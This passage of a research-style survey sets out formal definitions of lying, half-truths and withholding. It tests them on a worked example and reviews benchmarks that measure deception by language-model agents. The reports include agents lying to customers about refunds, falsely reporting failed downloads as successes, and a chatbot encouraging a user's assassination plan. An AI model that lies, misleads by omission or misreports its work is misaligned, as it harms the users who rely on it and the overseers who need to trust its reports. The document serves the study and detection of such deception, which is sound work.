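Ana is selling a van to Ben, and Cal works for her. The van passed its inspection on Monday, when its gearbox was sound. On Thursday:

1. The garage phones Ana to tell her that the gearbox has just failed on a test drive.
2. Ben asks Ana and Cal whether the gearbox is all right.
3. Ana replies to both of them that the van passed its inspection on Monday.
4. Cal tells Ben, in front of Ana, that the gearbox is sound.
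5. Ana tells Ben that he can collect the van on Saturday.

Let p stand for "the van passed its inspection" and g for "the gearbox is sound". Ben doesn't know the result of the inspection, but he assumes that the van passed if and only if its gearbox is sound. The initial model therefore needs only two worlds. Both p and g are true at s, the actual world, and both are false at f. Ana and Cal can tell these worlds apart, but Ben can't. The model leaves out the garage because its beliefs don't matter here. Suppose for now that only Ana hears the call and that the others have no idea it took place.

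**Turn 1.** The event *failure* can occur only if g is true, and it makes g false. Ana's arrow from *failure* leads back to it, while Ben's and Cal's lead to *nothing*. The update adds a world v, where the van has passed but the gearbox has failed, and v becomes the actual world. Ana's only arrow from v leads back to v, so she believes the gearbox has failed. Cal's leads to s, so he still believes it is sound. Ben's lead to s and f, so he has no belief either way. His assumption about inspections was correct until the gearbox failed.

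In turn 2, Ben's question shows that he has no view about the gearbox. This is true at every world in the model, so the question does not change the model.

**Turn 3.** Ana believes p, so her reply is truthful. Before updating, the investigator tests the conditions for a half-truth about p that leads Ben to g.

| Condition | Does it hold? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| C_AB p | yes | the transcript |
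| B_A p | yes | the model |
| ¬B_A B_B g | yes, because Ana is aware that Ben has no view | the model |
| B_A B_B (p → g) | yes | the model |
| B_A ¬g | yes | the model |
| ¬C_AB ¬g | yes | the transcript |
| I_A B_B p and I_A B_B g | unknown | neither |

Ben assumes Ana is sincere. She believes p at v and s but not at f, so the update removes his arrow to f and leaves only the one to s. He now falsely believes that the gearbox is sound, although Ana's statement was true.

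**Turn 4.** Cal communicates g and believes it, but it is false. This is an honest mistake:

C_CB g ∧ B_C g ∧ ¬g

Cal's statement leaves the model unchanged, because Ana and Ben already believed that Cal thought the gearbox was sound. But it makes the cause of Ben's false belief harder to identify. If the investigator deletes Ana's reply and replays the rest, Ben still ends up believing g, because Cal's statement now convinces him, and the reply wrongly appears to have made no difference. The investigator therefore has to compare the two versions immediately after turn 3, when Ben would have had no view without the reply.

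Ana's message in turn 5 is not about the gearbox and does not correct the false statement she just heard Cal make. Since turn 2, she has believed ¬g and not communicated it, which meets two of the conditions for withholding. The only other condition, which has yet to be established, is that she intends Ben not to believe ¬g. The first two conditions are stronger evidence of withholding here than in most conversations because Ben asked about the gearbox directly.

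### Changing who heard the call

Now suppose the call was on loudspeaker, so Cal heard it too, and Ana knew he had. At turn 1, Cal's arrow from *failure* now leads back to *failure*, so he also believes the gearbox has failed. When he tells Ben at turn 4 that it is sound, he believes this is false.

| Turn | What Ben believes about the gearbox afterwards | Verdict if only Ana heard the call | Verdict if Cal heard it too |
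|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no view | truthful report | truthful report |
| 2 | no view | question | question |
| 3 | sound | half-truth by Ana, if she intended Ben's conclusion | the same |
| 4 | sound | honest mistake by Cal | lie by Cal, if he intended Ben to believe him |
| 5 | sound | withholding by Ana, if she intended to keep Ben unaware | the same, and she is also covering for a lie |

The transcript is identical in both cases. The change at turn 1 also affects how the investigator must model turn 4, because Ana can now tell that Cal is lying. Her arrow from *lie* therefore has to lead back to *lie*. If the investigator treated her as a credulous hearer, the update would leave her believing everything.

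If Ben had secretly overheard the call instead, Ana's reply would still count as a half-truth, because the conditions for one concern what she believes about him. But Ben would go on believing that the gearbox had failed, so she would not have deceived him.

### Inferring intention from several messages

All the verdicts against Ana depend on what she intended. Bridewell and Isaac (2018), in *Reasoning About Deceit*, argue that an agent has to represent other people's motives to distinguish lies from false beliefs. The distinction affects how to respond, since a lie may call for a challenge and a false belief for an explanation. Isaac and Bridewell, in *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*, likewise classify deceptive speakers by their ulterior motives.

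Plan recognition, which means inferring someone's goal and plan from their actions, is one way to look for a motive. *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* (2013) explains that a single action usually fits many goals, but a sequence tends to fit fewer. *Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to agents' beliefs and turns recognition into an epistemic planning problem, which existing planners can solve.

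An investigator could list several goals Ana might have had and check how well each explains her messages. If she wanted Ben to know the condition of the van, she should have mentioned the phone call when he asked about the gearbox. If she wanted him to believe the gearbox was sound, both her reply and her silence after Cal's mistake make sense. Her reply alone might have been a careless answer to a question she had half heard, but that is less likely given that she also let Cal's statement pass.

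### Building the model from text

Longer records require software that builds the model from the text. *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue* (2025), which models how easily people in a conversation absorb new evidence, describes extracting propositions from language as crucial for a complete system. How well software can translate text into formulas depends on the formal language used. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024), the language model LLaMa 3.1 8B translated 91 per cent of sentences about beliefs into an equivalent formula in a high-level language, compared with 42 per cent for a lower-level form.

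Most research in this area has tested whether language models can keep track of beliefs in puzzles. *MindGames* (Sileo and Lernould, 2023) generated its puzzles from dynamic epistemic logic. In one setup, each person can see whether the others have mud on their foreheads but cannot see their own. After some public announcements, the model must decide whether a statement such as "Alice can know whether Bob is muddy" follows. A program called SMCDEL computed the correct answers.

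Models in the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 174 billion parameters, showed no clear improvement with size. Two researchers averaged 94 per cent. GPT-4 solved 70 per cent of a sample of only 20 puzzles. One puzzle it failed included an explicit announcement that not everyone's forehead was muddy, but GPT-4 denied that a listener could know whether everyone's was. A small classifier trained on 11,200 puzzles reached 83 per cent, which suggests that many of the puzzles can be answered from surface cues. The puzzles use S5 and truthful announcements, so nobody in them can lie or have a false belief.

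### DEL-ToM

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *DEL-ToM*, included false beliefs and used the logic to check each step of a model's reasoning as well as its answer. They wanted to improve small language models without retraining them, so they trained a separate verifier:

1. A script from Hi-ToM, an existing benchmark, generated 20,000 examples. In these stories people enter and leave rooms, move objects, and make claims about where the objects are.
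2. A simulator treated each sentence as an action and applied product update. After every sentence it computed the belief in question, such as where Mary thinks Alice thinks the chocolate is.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote out its own reasoning about the same stories, sentence by sentence. Each step counted as correct if it matched the simulator's result.
4. Wu and colleagues trained the verifier, which they call the Process Belief Model, to predict these labels. It is a version of Llama 3.1 8B, and training took less than three hours on one processor.

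To answer a new question, a small language model writes up to 1,024 separate chains of reasoning, and the verifier scores every step. A program combines the step scores into a score for each chain, for example by multiplying them or taking the lowest. It then adds up the scores of all the chains that reach the same answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. Wu and colleagues also tried beam search, in which the verifier scores partial chains and the model continues only the best.

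| Language model | Test | One attempt | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | Hi-ToM | 47.4% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Hi-ToM | 75.1% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, with beam search | Hi-ToM | 60.4% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | hand-written stories | 84.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | hand-written stories | 18.1% | 40.6% |

Choosing the most common answer did not help, so the improvement comes from the verifier, not just from having more attempts. The gains on hand-written stories also show that the verifier learned more than the patterns of one script. The exact figures are less reliable. Wu and colleagues report the best of four ways of combining the step scores, which inflates the results if they chose it using the test questions. Nearly all the Hi-ToM scores with the verifier are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which would be consistent with a test of only 40 questions at each depth of belief. The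 verifier also made some results worse. With beam search, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on questions about where an object really was fell from 96.5 to 80 per cent.

DEL-ToM tested belief tracking, and a story in its prompt shows how this differs from detecting deception. Liam moves some celery to a red bathtub and later tells everyone it is in a white one. This is a lie by the definition that omits intention, but the question is where Owen thinks Liam thinks Chloe thinks the celery is, not whether Liam lied. The prompt also includes the rule that a listener believes a speaker who left the room after the listener did. An investigator with a real transcript has no such rule and has to find out whom people trusted.

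### Recursive perspective-taking

Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, introduced a method called RecToM that constructs one person's view inside another's. Applied to the van, it would find out what Ana thinks Ben believes as follows:

1. A language model turns each message into facts and events, and a program lists the facts that hold after each one.
2. From this list, RecToM keeps what Ana could observe. Where she observed nothing, it carries her earlier beliefs forward.
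3. It then does the same for Ben, starting from Ana's version of events instead of the full record.
4. It reads the answer from the last state in the resulting list.

On 400 Hi-ToM questions, RecToM scored 100 per cent with GPT-5.4. The best rival method scored 90.25 per cent, and ordinary step-by-step prompting scored 77.75 per cent. On FanToM, a benchmark of conversations that people join and leave, RecToM scored 97.5 per cent with GPT-5.4 and 86.1 per cent with the smaller Gemma 4.

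Keeping an explicit list of facts made the biggest difference. Without it, accuracy on Hi-ToM fell by 4 to 11 points, depending on the language model. When the language model did the updating instead of a program, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. Most of the remaining errors on FanToM came from misjudging what people had heard or understood. For example, RecToM sometimes treated a person who caught only the end of a conversation as having heard all of it.

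RecToM treats any fact missing from a person's list as false for that person. This works for puzzles about where an object is, but it means everyone has a view about everything, so no statement could count as a bluff. Lei and colleagues also acknowledge that they take the rules about who can observe what from the task description.

*Should I Trust You?*, by Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, is closer to catching deceivers. It studies Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray one another. The researchers extract the proposals from players' messages and calculate how much each player would gain from them, to find offers that are too good to be true. The method accounts for the speaker's incentives, which the belief-tracking puzzles leave out.

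### Following arguments instead of possible worlds

In *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025) represent a conversation as a network of arguments that support or attack one another. Each argument has a strength, which supporting arguments raise and attacking arguments lower. Each person also has beliefs about the arguments and the links between them. If Ben believes that the van passed, and that this supports the gearbox being sound, then at the next step he will believe the gearbox is sound, provided he believes nothing that attacks this conclusion. A similar rule covers attacks, and beliefs otherwise persist.

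In this framework, manipulation requires a change in the hearer's beliefs, an intention to cause that change, and concealment. An argument is concealed relative to a conclusion if the hearer accepts a chain of links between the two but sees no direct connection.

Brännström and colleagues apply this to the real case of a man sentenced to nine years for an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a chatbot that he thought his purpose was to assassinate her. The chatbot called the idea very wise, and when he asked why, it replied that he was very well trained. In their analysis, the strength his original statement has for him rises from 0.2 to 0.8 after the praise, falls to 0.4 when he questions it, and returns to 0.8 after the chatbot's answer. They count him as believing the statement when its strength is above 0.3. Dynamic epistemic logic cannot represent this kind of gradual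 reinforcement.

But the verdict depends on beliefs that Brännström and colleagues assume and acknowledge to be unobservable. They classify the man's opening statement as a lie because they assume he disbelieved it, but nothing in the messages they quote supports that assumption. If he already believed it, the chatbot did not convince him of it, although it may have made him more determined. They also assume that the chatbot disbelieved its own praise, which raises the difficulties of attributing beliefs to language models.

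Their treatment of intention is also too broad. They represent it as a belief about what the hearer will believe next, so a speaker who foresees a false belief meets the condition even if she hopes it won't arise, as with Bonnet and colleagues' definition of deception. They leave the automatic analysis of real dialogues to future work.

### How the procedure fails

*The investigator gets observability wrong.* A log may record that a message reached Cal's phone without recording whether he read it, or whether Ana thought he had. As with the loudspeaker, this error can make a mistake look like a lie. The remedy is to replay the conversation under each plausible assumption.

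*The model omits a background belief.* Ben assumes that a van that passes inspection has a sound gearbox, but he never says so. A program that builds the model only from the transcript could therefore miss this assumption. In the model, Ben would then have no belief about the gearbox after Ana's reply, and the program would find no half-truth. Conversely, if Ben knew that inspections reveal little about gearboxes, and Ana was aware that he knew, a program whose model included the assumption would wrongly flag her reply.

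*Several intentions can fit the same record.* Ana may have booked a replacement gearbox for Friday and wanted to avoid alarming Ben about a fault that would be fixed before he collected the van. That would explain her messages just as well as a plan to cheat him would. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as an order for the part, may be the only way to decide between the two explanations.

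Manipulation is harder to detect when speakers know that somebody may check the record, because a manipulator can then choose messages that also fit an innocent goal. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) distinguishes keyhole recognition, in which the observed agent doesn't know about the observer, from obstructed recognition, in which she knows and deliberately interferes. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), the vast majority of plan recognition methods at that time were for the keyhole case.

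*The speaker models the hearer more deeply than the investigator does.* Suppose Ben suspects that Ana secretly wants to keep the van and will invent faults to put him off. Ana realises this and tells him, truthfully, that the gearbox has failed, expecting him to conclude that it is fine. If the investigator checks only what Ana believes about the gearbox, her statement looks sincere and helpful. To find the deception, the investigator has to model what Ana believes about Ben's beliefs about her motives.

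Adding more levels helps only until a speaker reasons one level further. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) instead has the less sophisticated agent watch for behaviour that does not fit its model of the other agent. This can alert it to deception even if it cannot understand how the deception works, and it then responds with a credible threat. In two kinds of game, one of them zero-sum, this reduced exploitation by deeper reasoners. An investigator could similarly flag messages that none of her hypotheses about the speaker would predict, such as a seller volunteering a serious fault to a distrustful buyer. An unusually honest seller would trigger the same flag, so the flag justifies looking for more evidence but does not establish manipulation.

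## What behavioural deception tests measure and miss

An investigator judging Ana has to infer what she believed and intended from a conversation that has already happened. A behavioural deception test gives the tester more control, because the tester writes the scenario, decides what information the language model gets, and runs the scenario many times with and without a reason to deceive. Recent tests differ widely in how they do this, and writing their criteria as formulas shows which parts of the formal definitions each test checks.

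### Statements under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested 30 language models on 1,500 examples. Each example has a proposition with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The test has three steps:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example while drafting a press statement.
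2. In separate conversations, a neutral prompt asks about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, two related questions check whether the model's other answers fit.
3. Another language model works out which answer each reply gives, and a program compares them.

Let B⁰_a p mean that a consistently answers p in a neutral setting. The criterion for a lie is then

C_ab p ∧ B⁰_a ¬p

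This is the definition of lying that leaves out intention, with neutral answers used as evidence of belief. Ren and colleagues' definition includes an intention that the hearer believe the statement, but they build that intention into the scenarios and do not check for it. The hearer's beliefs do not affect the result, so a statement can count as a lie even if nobody would believe it.

GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent of examples, Grok 2 in 63 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest about what they knew (−0.60). Later models do much better. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 private examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72 per cent for honesty and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking scores 95 per cent.

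The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so it includes evasive replies and examples where the model has no stable belief. Together these make up about 25 to 35 per cent of responses. Scale Labs acknowledge that unclear beliefs raise a model's score. In 27 per cent of the private examples, the prompt supplies the facts, and the test is scored as if the model believes them.

Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. This confirms that the model could tell its statements were false, but a model that was only playing a role could tell this too, so the result does not resolve Smith and colleagues' objection that some of these scenarios invite role-play.

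### Verifying knowledge before counting a lie

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) presents KnownLieBench, which tests customer-service agents. In one case, a shop owes a customer a refund to her card but would rather keep the money. Before the conversation, the model reads the policy and her record, then answers a neutral question about what she is entitled to. The benchmark scores only the conversations that follow a correct answer.

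The agent then talks to a simulated customer under one of three sets of instructions. One gives it a business incentive without mentioning lying, another tells it to deny the entitlement and invent an explanation, and the third, an honest control, gives it no conflicting incentive. The benchmark has 112 cases in eight areas of customer service, and testing covered more than 18,000 conversations with 18 models.

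On average, the agents made false claims in about a quarter of scored conversations when they had only the incentive, and in about 69 per cent when told to lie. GPT-5.5 made none in either setting, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half of conversations with the incentive alone. With customers who began with little trust, Gemini 2.5 Flash made false claims in 9 per cent of conversations with the incentive alone and in 88 per cent when told to lie. A test that only told models to lie would have missed the difference between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

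With e for "the customer is entitled to the refund" and q for the agent's false claim, the criterion is

B⁰_a e ∧ C_ab q ∧ ¬q

If q is "you are not entitled to a refund", the agent has contradicted what it just showed it knows. But q can also be an invented fee or deadline, which the knowledge check does not cover. In about a third of the incentive-only conversations containing a lie, the agent also disclosed at some point what the company owed the customer. Excluding those conversations lowers the rate of lying from 21.9 to 14.7 per cent for the 15 models in this comparison.

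In the honest control, the rate of false claims was at most 2.1 per cent for each model reported. This is good evidence that most of the false claims under incentive were not ordinary mistakes, which should be about as common without the incentive. But it does not rule out bluffing, such as inventing a fee because it sounds useful, with no view about whether the fee exists. An incentive would make bluffing more common too.

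KnownLieBench also measures whether lies succeed. The simulated customer can look up the policy, and is more likely to do so if her trust is low. Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18 per cent of incentive-driven lies succeeded with low-trust customers and 58 per cent with high-trust customers, although the rate of lying stayed near 38 per cent. In seven of the eight areas, a lie counts as successful if the customer does not detect it and does not get what the company owes her. This criterion comes close to deception by lying, but it treats a customer who doubts the agent and gives up the same as one who believes it.

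### Adding a temptation

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,532 pairs of tasks in 28 professional settings. The two tasks in each pair have the same facts, files and tools, but one adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict between goals.

In one pair, an agent has to download an inspection document for an aircraft repair and report to the person who keeps the records, who cannot see the agent's files or tool logs. The download fails with an explicit error message. In the neutral version, the agent is asked for the status of the evidence for a routine review, while in the tempting version it is told that users cannot review the files, so it should "just return the download location".

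A judge, itself a language model, decides whether the agent misrepresented the information it had. With E_a ¬p for "a has received evidence that p is false", the criterion is roughly

E_a ¬p ∧ C_ab p

Here C_ab p has to cover misleading omissions and actions as well as statements. Averaged over nine models, the judge found deception in these shares of runs:

| Type of task | Neutral version | Tempting version | Range across models, tempting version |
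|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% | 27.1–80.6% |
| Coding | 9.7% | 37.3% | 10.7–68.1% |
| Long workflows in which facts change | 31.3% | 87.0% | 47.8–99.6% |

An agent can receive evidence without believing it. In the long workflows, an agent that has lost track of an update can write the same report as one that is hiding it. The judge rated four of the nine models deceptive in more than half of the neutral long workflows, and carelessness is a plausible explanation for some of those results. The increase between versions is better evidence of deception, because both versions contain the same facts. But "just return the download location" can be read as an order, so some of the increase may come from models obeying it.

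### How far the listener's beliefs move

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measured the effect of deception on the listener. They tested eight models in four kinds of conversation: persuading someone to view a house, giving nutrition advice, asking for a charitable donation and bargaining over items.

Their measure, belief misalignment, treats the world as a list of facts. Let φᵢ be 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false, and let bᵢ be the probability that the listener gives it. After n messages from the speaker, the score is

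(1/n) × (Σᵢ |φᵢ − bᵢ after| − Σᵢ |φᵢ − bᵢ before|)

A positive score means that the listener has moved away from the truth. A language model estimates the listener's beliefs from the conversation.

Suppose a house is small and has no garage, and a buyer gives "it is large" and "it has a garage" a probability of 0.5 each. Her total error is 1. If the seller says the house is large and her belief in that rises to 0.9, the error becomes 1.4 and the score is 0.4. If the same message also admits that there is no garage, and her belief in a garage falls to 0.1, the error is 1 again and the score is zero. Scoring each fact separately would prevent the truth about the garage from cancelling out the lie about the size.

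Without degrees of belief, the criterion is close to the effect required for deception:

(a's messages ⇒ B_b p) ∧ ¬p

Belief misalignment does not take into account what the speaker believes or intends, but its scores matched human judgements fairly well. Annotators rated 60 conversations for deceptiveness, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures. The measure that scored 0.74 counts any change of belief, including changes towards the truth. With only 60 conversations, the difference between 0.74 and 0.79 could be due to chance.

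Abdulhai and colleagues report that models were deceptive in about 26 per cent of turns without being told to deceive. That figure matches the average of a simpler measure, in which a judge model labels each message as deceptive or not, so it should not be read as the share of messages that gave the listener a false belief.

### Impostors in Among Us

In the game Among Us, crewmates complete tasks while hidden impostors kill them, and the survivors hold meetings to vote out suspects. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-based games with Llama 3.2 playing every role. They then had Gemini sort what the players said into three types of deception, which correspond roughly to these formulas:

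- falsification, or stating something known to be false: C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p;
- concealment, or leaving out a relevant fact: ¬C_ab p ∧ B_a p;
- equivocation, or misleading with vague but technically true language: C_ab p ∧ p, where p invites a false conclusion.

Equivocation made up 91.2 per cent of the deceptive utterances, falsification 2.2 per cent and concealment 0.7 per cent; the rest were unclassified. Equivocation increased as players voted out more suspects, but no type of deception reliably predicted winning.

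The figure for concealment is low because the classifier labels individual utterances, whereas under the formula for withholding, an impostor who wants to stay hidden withholds her role throughout every meeting, whatever she talks about. The figure for equivocation may be too high, because the coding scheme has no category for honest remarks. Even crewmates, who had no secret role to hide, received deception labels. About 98 per cent of utterances were directives, such as suggestions about which room to check, so some of the equivocation may just be vague conversation.

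### Eight cases compared

The table shows how the formal definitions and the five tests would treat the shop chatbot's claim that a phone is waterproof, and some variations on it. Unless otherwise noted, the phone is not waterproof, the customer has no prior view and trusts the chatbot, and the chatbot intends her to believe what it tells her.

| Case | Formal account | MASK | KnownLieBench | DecepEval | Belief misalignment | Among Us coding |
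|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright lie | lie and deception | lie | successful lie, if she also loses what the shop owes her | deceptive | positive | falsification |
| Bluff: the chatbot has no view | bluff | no belief, so no lie | excluded | deceptive if it claims evidence it lacks | positive | no matching category |
| Failed lie: she already knows the truth | lie without deception | lie | detected lie | deceptive | about zero | falsification |
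| Half-truth: it truthfully says that kayakers buy the phone | half-truth and deception | evasion | no lie | deceptive if the judge spots the implication | positive | equivocation |
| Withholding: it avoids the subject and she stays undecided | withholding, if intended | evasion | no lie | deceptive if the task required disclosure | about zero | concealment, if noticed |
| Lie about a belief: it says the technician thinks the phone is waterproof, knowing he doesn't | lie | lie, if the proposition is about his belief | lie, if the record shows his belief | deceptive, if it had evidence of his belief | misses his belief unless it is on the list | falsification |
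| Honest error: it believes the phone is waterproof | sincere communication | honest but inaccurate | excluded | not deceptive, unless it overlooked evidence | positive | no matching category |
| True statement that it believes false | lie, but no false belief | lie | excluded | deceptive if its evidence was wrong | negative | probably missed |

MASK handles the last case correctly because it compares the statement with the chatbot's belief and ignores the truth. KnownLieBench excludes the case, since a chatbot that is wrong about the phone fails the knowledge check. Belief misalignment even gives the chatbot a favourable score, because its attempted deception moved the customer closer to the truth.

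An honest error, a lie and a bluff all get the same score for belief misalignment because they leave the customer equally wrong. MASK does not count a bluff against the chatbot, so a sales chatbot that makes claims without regard for their truth could have an excellent MASK score.

MASK misses the half-truth because its judge looks for a definite answer to a fixed question, and a remark about kayakers does not give one. KnownLieBench misses it because its judge must quote a false claim, and the remark contains none. According to a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, the test marks lies of omission as evasion, although they still manipulate what the user believes.

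*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 50 benchmarks and finds that all of them test for false statements but only 18 per cent test for omission. Three touch on misleading truths, but none focuses on them. Testing for omission requires specifying what the model should have said, and testing for misleading truths requires judging what the hearer will infer.

Some tests add a condition on withholding that the formal definition lacks. The judge's instructions in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) exclude shortened answers, irrelevant details, protecting private information and openly refusing to disclose something. They also exclude honest errors and deceptive plans that the model considers but abandons.

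A lie about the technician's belief is easy to miss because most tests start with a list of facts about the world. The list can include facts about beliefs, but only if someone thinks of them in advance.

### The case for judging by effects

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. Shi and colleagues give three possible explanations. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible answer, its training may have rewarded agreement with users, or it may have an objective that the user's false belief helps it achieve. In each case, the user reads the same sentence and may take an ineffective supplement.

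Under a behavioural definition, deception means producing outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs. Why the system produces those outputs is a separate empirical question. A regulator can therefore act on a pattern of misleading claims without first settling whether language models have beliefs. The definition also applies to systems that are too large or too secret to model.

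Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, take a similar approach, based on research into animal signals. On their functional definition, a signal is deceptive if:

1. the receiver's action benefits the signaller, or could do so;
2. the action is reasonable given what the receiver believes;
3. the receiver's belief does not match the signaller's.

Behavioural deception tests look for three signs that distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a model produces unfounded content by mistake. Deceptive signals become more likely when they are more useful to the signaller, recur in similar situations, and measurably affect what receivers believe and do. Experimenters can look for all three signs by varying the incentives and repeating the test.

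These tests also produce rates, which developers can use to check whether a new version of a model is more honest than the last. A formal verdict on one conversation can't show this. Developers can also use the measurements in training. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model to reduce belief misalignment in the house conversations, and it scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version. Its average task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, so the training may have made it worse at the task.

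The strongest reason to test behaviour is that it can reveal things nobody thought to model. In KnownLieBench, 82 to 96 per cent of lies outside debt collection involved a company policy that the agent had misrepresented or made up. An epistemic planner could discover this tactic only if the modeller had already listed it as an action. In DecepEval, when Xu and colleagues increased the number of temptations in a task from one to four, Claude Opus 5's rate of deception fell from 58.7 to 19.3 per cent because it refused more often. They suggest that several temptations together made the manipulation obvious. An epistemic model of the task would not have predicted this drop.

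### The formal reply

Anyone who wants to stop the chatbot's false claims about the supplement still needs to know why it makes them. Better information can correct an honest error, but it will not help if the chatbot already knows the truth and has a reason to hide it. Shi and colleagues agree that the remedies differ. Defining deception by its effects is a good way to decide where to investigate, but investigators will then need evidence about belief and intention.

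Chen and colleagues' definition also depends on belief, because its third condition refers to what the signaller believes. However, its three numbered conditions leave out causation. Suppose the chatbot truthfully says that the phone is not waterproof, but the customer thinks the chatbot is wrong and buys the phone to take kayaking. The sale benefits the shop, her purchase is reasonable given her belief, and her belief differs from the chatbot's. All three conditions hold, although the chatbot was candid. Chen and colleagues say in their commentary that the signal must induce the false belief, and this requirement belongs in the definition.

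Measuring a hearer's beliefs before and after a conversation also cannot detect withholding that leaves her as uninformed as before. To see its effect, we have to compare what she believes now with what she would have believed if the speaker had shared the information. An epistemic model makes this comparison easy, since we can add the missing message and run the update again.

Measured deception rates depend on the choice of scenarios. In DecepEval's long workflows, GPT 5.6 Sol was deceptive in 1.5 per cent of neutral runs and 47.8 per cent of tempting ones. Neither figure measures how often it deceives in ordinary use, and a score of zero shows only that a model did not deceive anyone in the runs tested. A complete plan search does not depend on sampled runs, but only behavioural tests can show what a language model tends to do.

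A formula can also make a judge's verdict easier to check. Xu and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human annotators on 97 of 100 examples, and that the disagreements were mainly about implicit concealment. If judges had to name the statement p and the false conclusion q that the hearer would draw, others could see where they disagreed. KnownLieBench partly does this by having its judge extract specific facts about the conversation, which a program turns into a verdict.

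### Generating tests from event models

The two approaches fit together well because a good test scenario already contains much of an epistemic model. Before writing a DecepEval task about tools or long workflows, Xu and colleagues fill in a form that covers these points:

| Part of the test scenario | Part of the epistemic model |
|---|---|
| Facts at the start | facts true at the actual world |
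| Evidence the agent can observe | the agent's arrows |
| What the recipient can see | the recipient's arrows |
| Order of events | sequence of event models |
| Decision points | available actions |
| Pressure, incentive, opportunity or conflict | only the opportunity, through who can see what |

In the aircraft example, let p be "the agent has downloaded the document". The failed download is an event that the agent can distinguish from a successful one, but the recipient can't. Afterwards, the agent believes ¬p and the recipient has no view on p. Under product update, a false report of success would make a credulous recipient believe p.

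A program could then generate a version in which the agent knows that the recipient automatically receives the error log. Like Shkolnikov's experiment with the manager Amy, this would test whether false reports become less common when the recipient already knows the truth. DecepEval does not test this, because it keeps the recipient's access the same in both versions of a task. False reports could also become less common because the agent expects to be punished, so the scenarios would need to keep the penalty for a false report constant.

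The same method could fill the gap in tests for half-truths. Suppose the recipient assumes that any folder named in a report contains the document. The agent could create an empty folder and truthfully report the folder's location. The epistemic model would show that this true statement leads her to believe falsely that the document is there, so the scenario comes with the label "half-truth available". A planner could find less obvious examples by searching for deceptive plans that contain no false announcements. A model that never lies on MASK might still carry out such a plan.

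A program could generate tests for withholding by comparing the recipient's beliefs with and without each disclosure. The form the agent must fill in would show which disclosures it has a duty to make. The program could also use goals about nested beliefs to generate tests for lies about what somebody else believes.

Behavioural research can improve the formal models in return. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a naive listener, a credulous hearer with degrees of belief, who treats each statement as true with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, a listener who starts at 0.5 moves to 0.9 after hearing a claim and to about 0.99 after hearing it again. One who starts at 0.01 moves only to about 0.08, and her beliefs stay consistent. A combined model could use event models to track who heard each message and these probabilities to track how strongly each person believed it. But the naive listener treats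 every repetition as new evidence, which suits a gullible hearer better than a careful one.

*WOLF* (2025), a benchmark based on the game Werewolf, collects judgements from both the speaker and the other players about whether each statement is deceptive. A modeller could compare these judgements with the beliefs that an epistemic model predicts for each player. If the model predicts that everyone will trust a statement but most players call it deceptive, the modeller has probably made a mistake in the model's arrows, which represent what each player considers possible.

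Generated scenarios still have to look realistic. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts about people called Alice and Bob, names common in epistemic logic examples, because a language model may recognise such prompts as tests in which nobody will be deceived. DecepEval uses a practical compromise for its tool-use and long-workflow tasks. Researchers wrote 110 scenarios by hand, then used templates and a language model to expand them into 1,100 pairs.

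Even in generated scenarios, deciding what a free-form reply communicates remains a source of error. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels disagreed with MASK's automatic ones in about 14 per cent of cases.

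## Verifying that a communication protocol is honest

Behavioural tests only sample what an agent does. If agents communicate by a protocol, a fixed set of rules for who may send which message and when, a designer can check every conversation the protocol allows before anyone uses the system. A program called a model checker takes a description of the protocol and a formula, and determines whether the formula holds in every run, meaning every sequence of states the system can pass through. If the formula fails in some run, the model checker can usually print that run to show the designer what went wrong.

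Formulas about runs need two temporal operators. G p means that p is true now and at every later moment, and F p means that p is true now or at some later moment.

### Three requirements

For a speaker a and a hearer b, an honest protocol should meet three requirements:

- Sincerity, G(C_ab p → B_a p): a tells b only what a believes.
- Disclosure, G((B_a p ∧ O_ab p) → F C_ab p): if a believes p and owes it to b, a eventually tells b.
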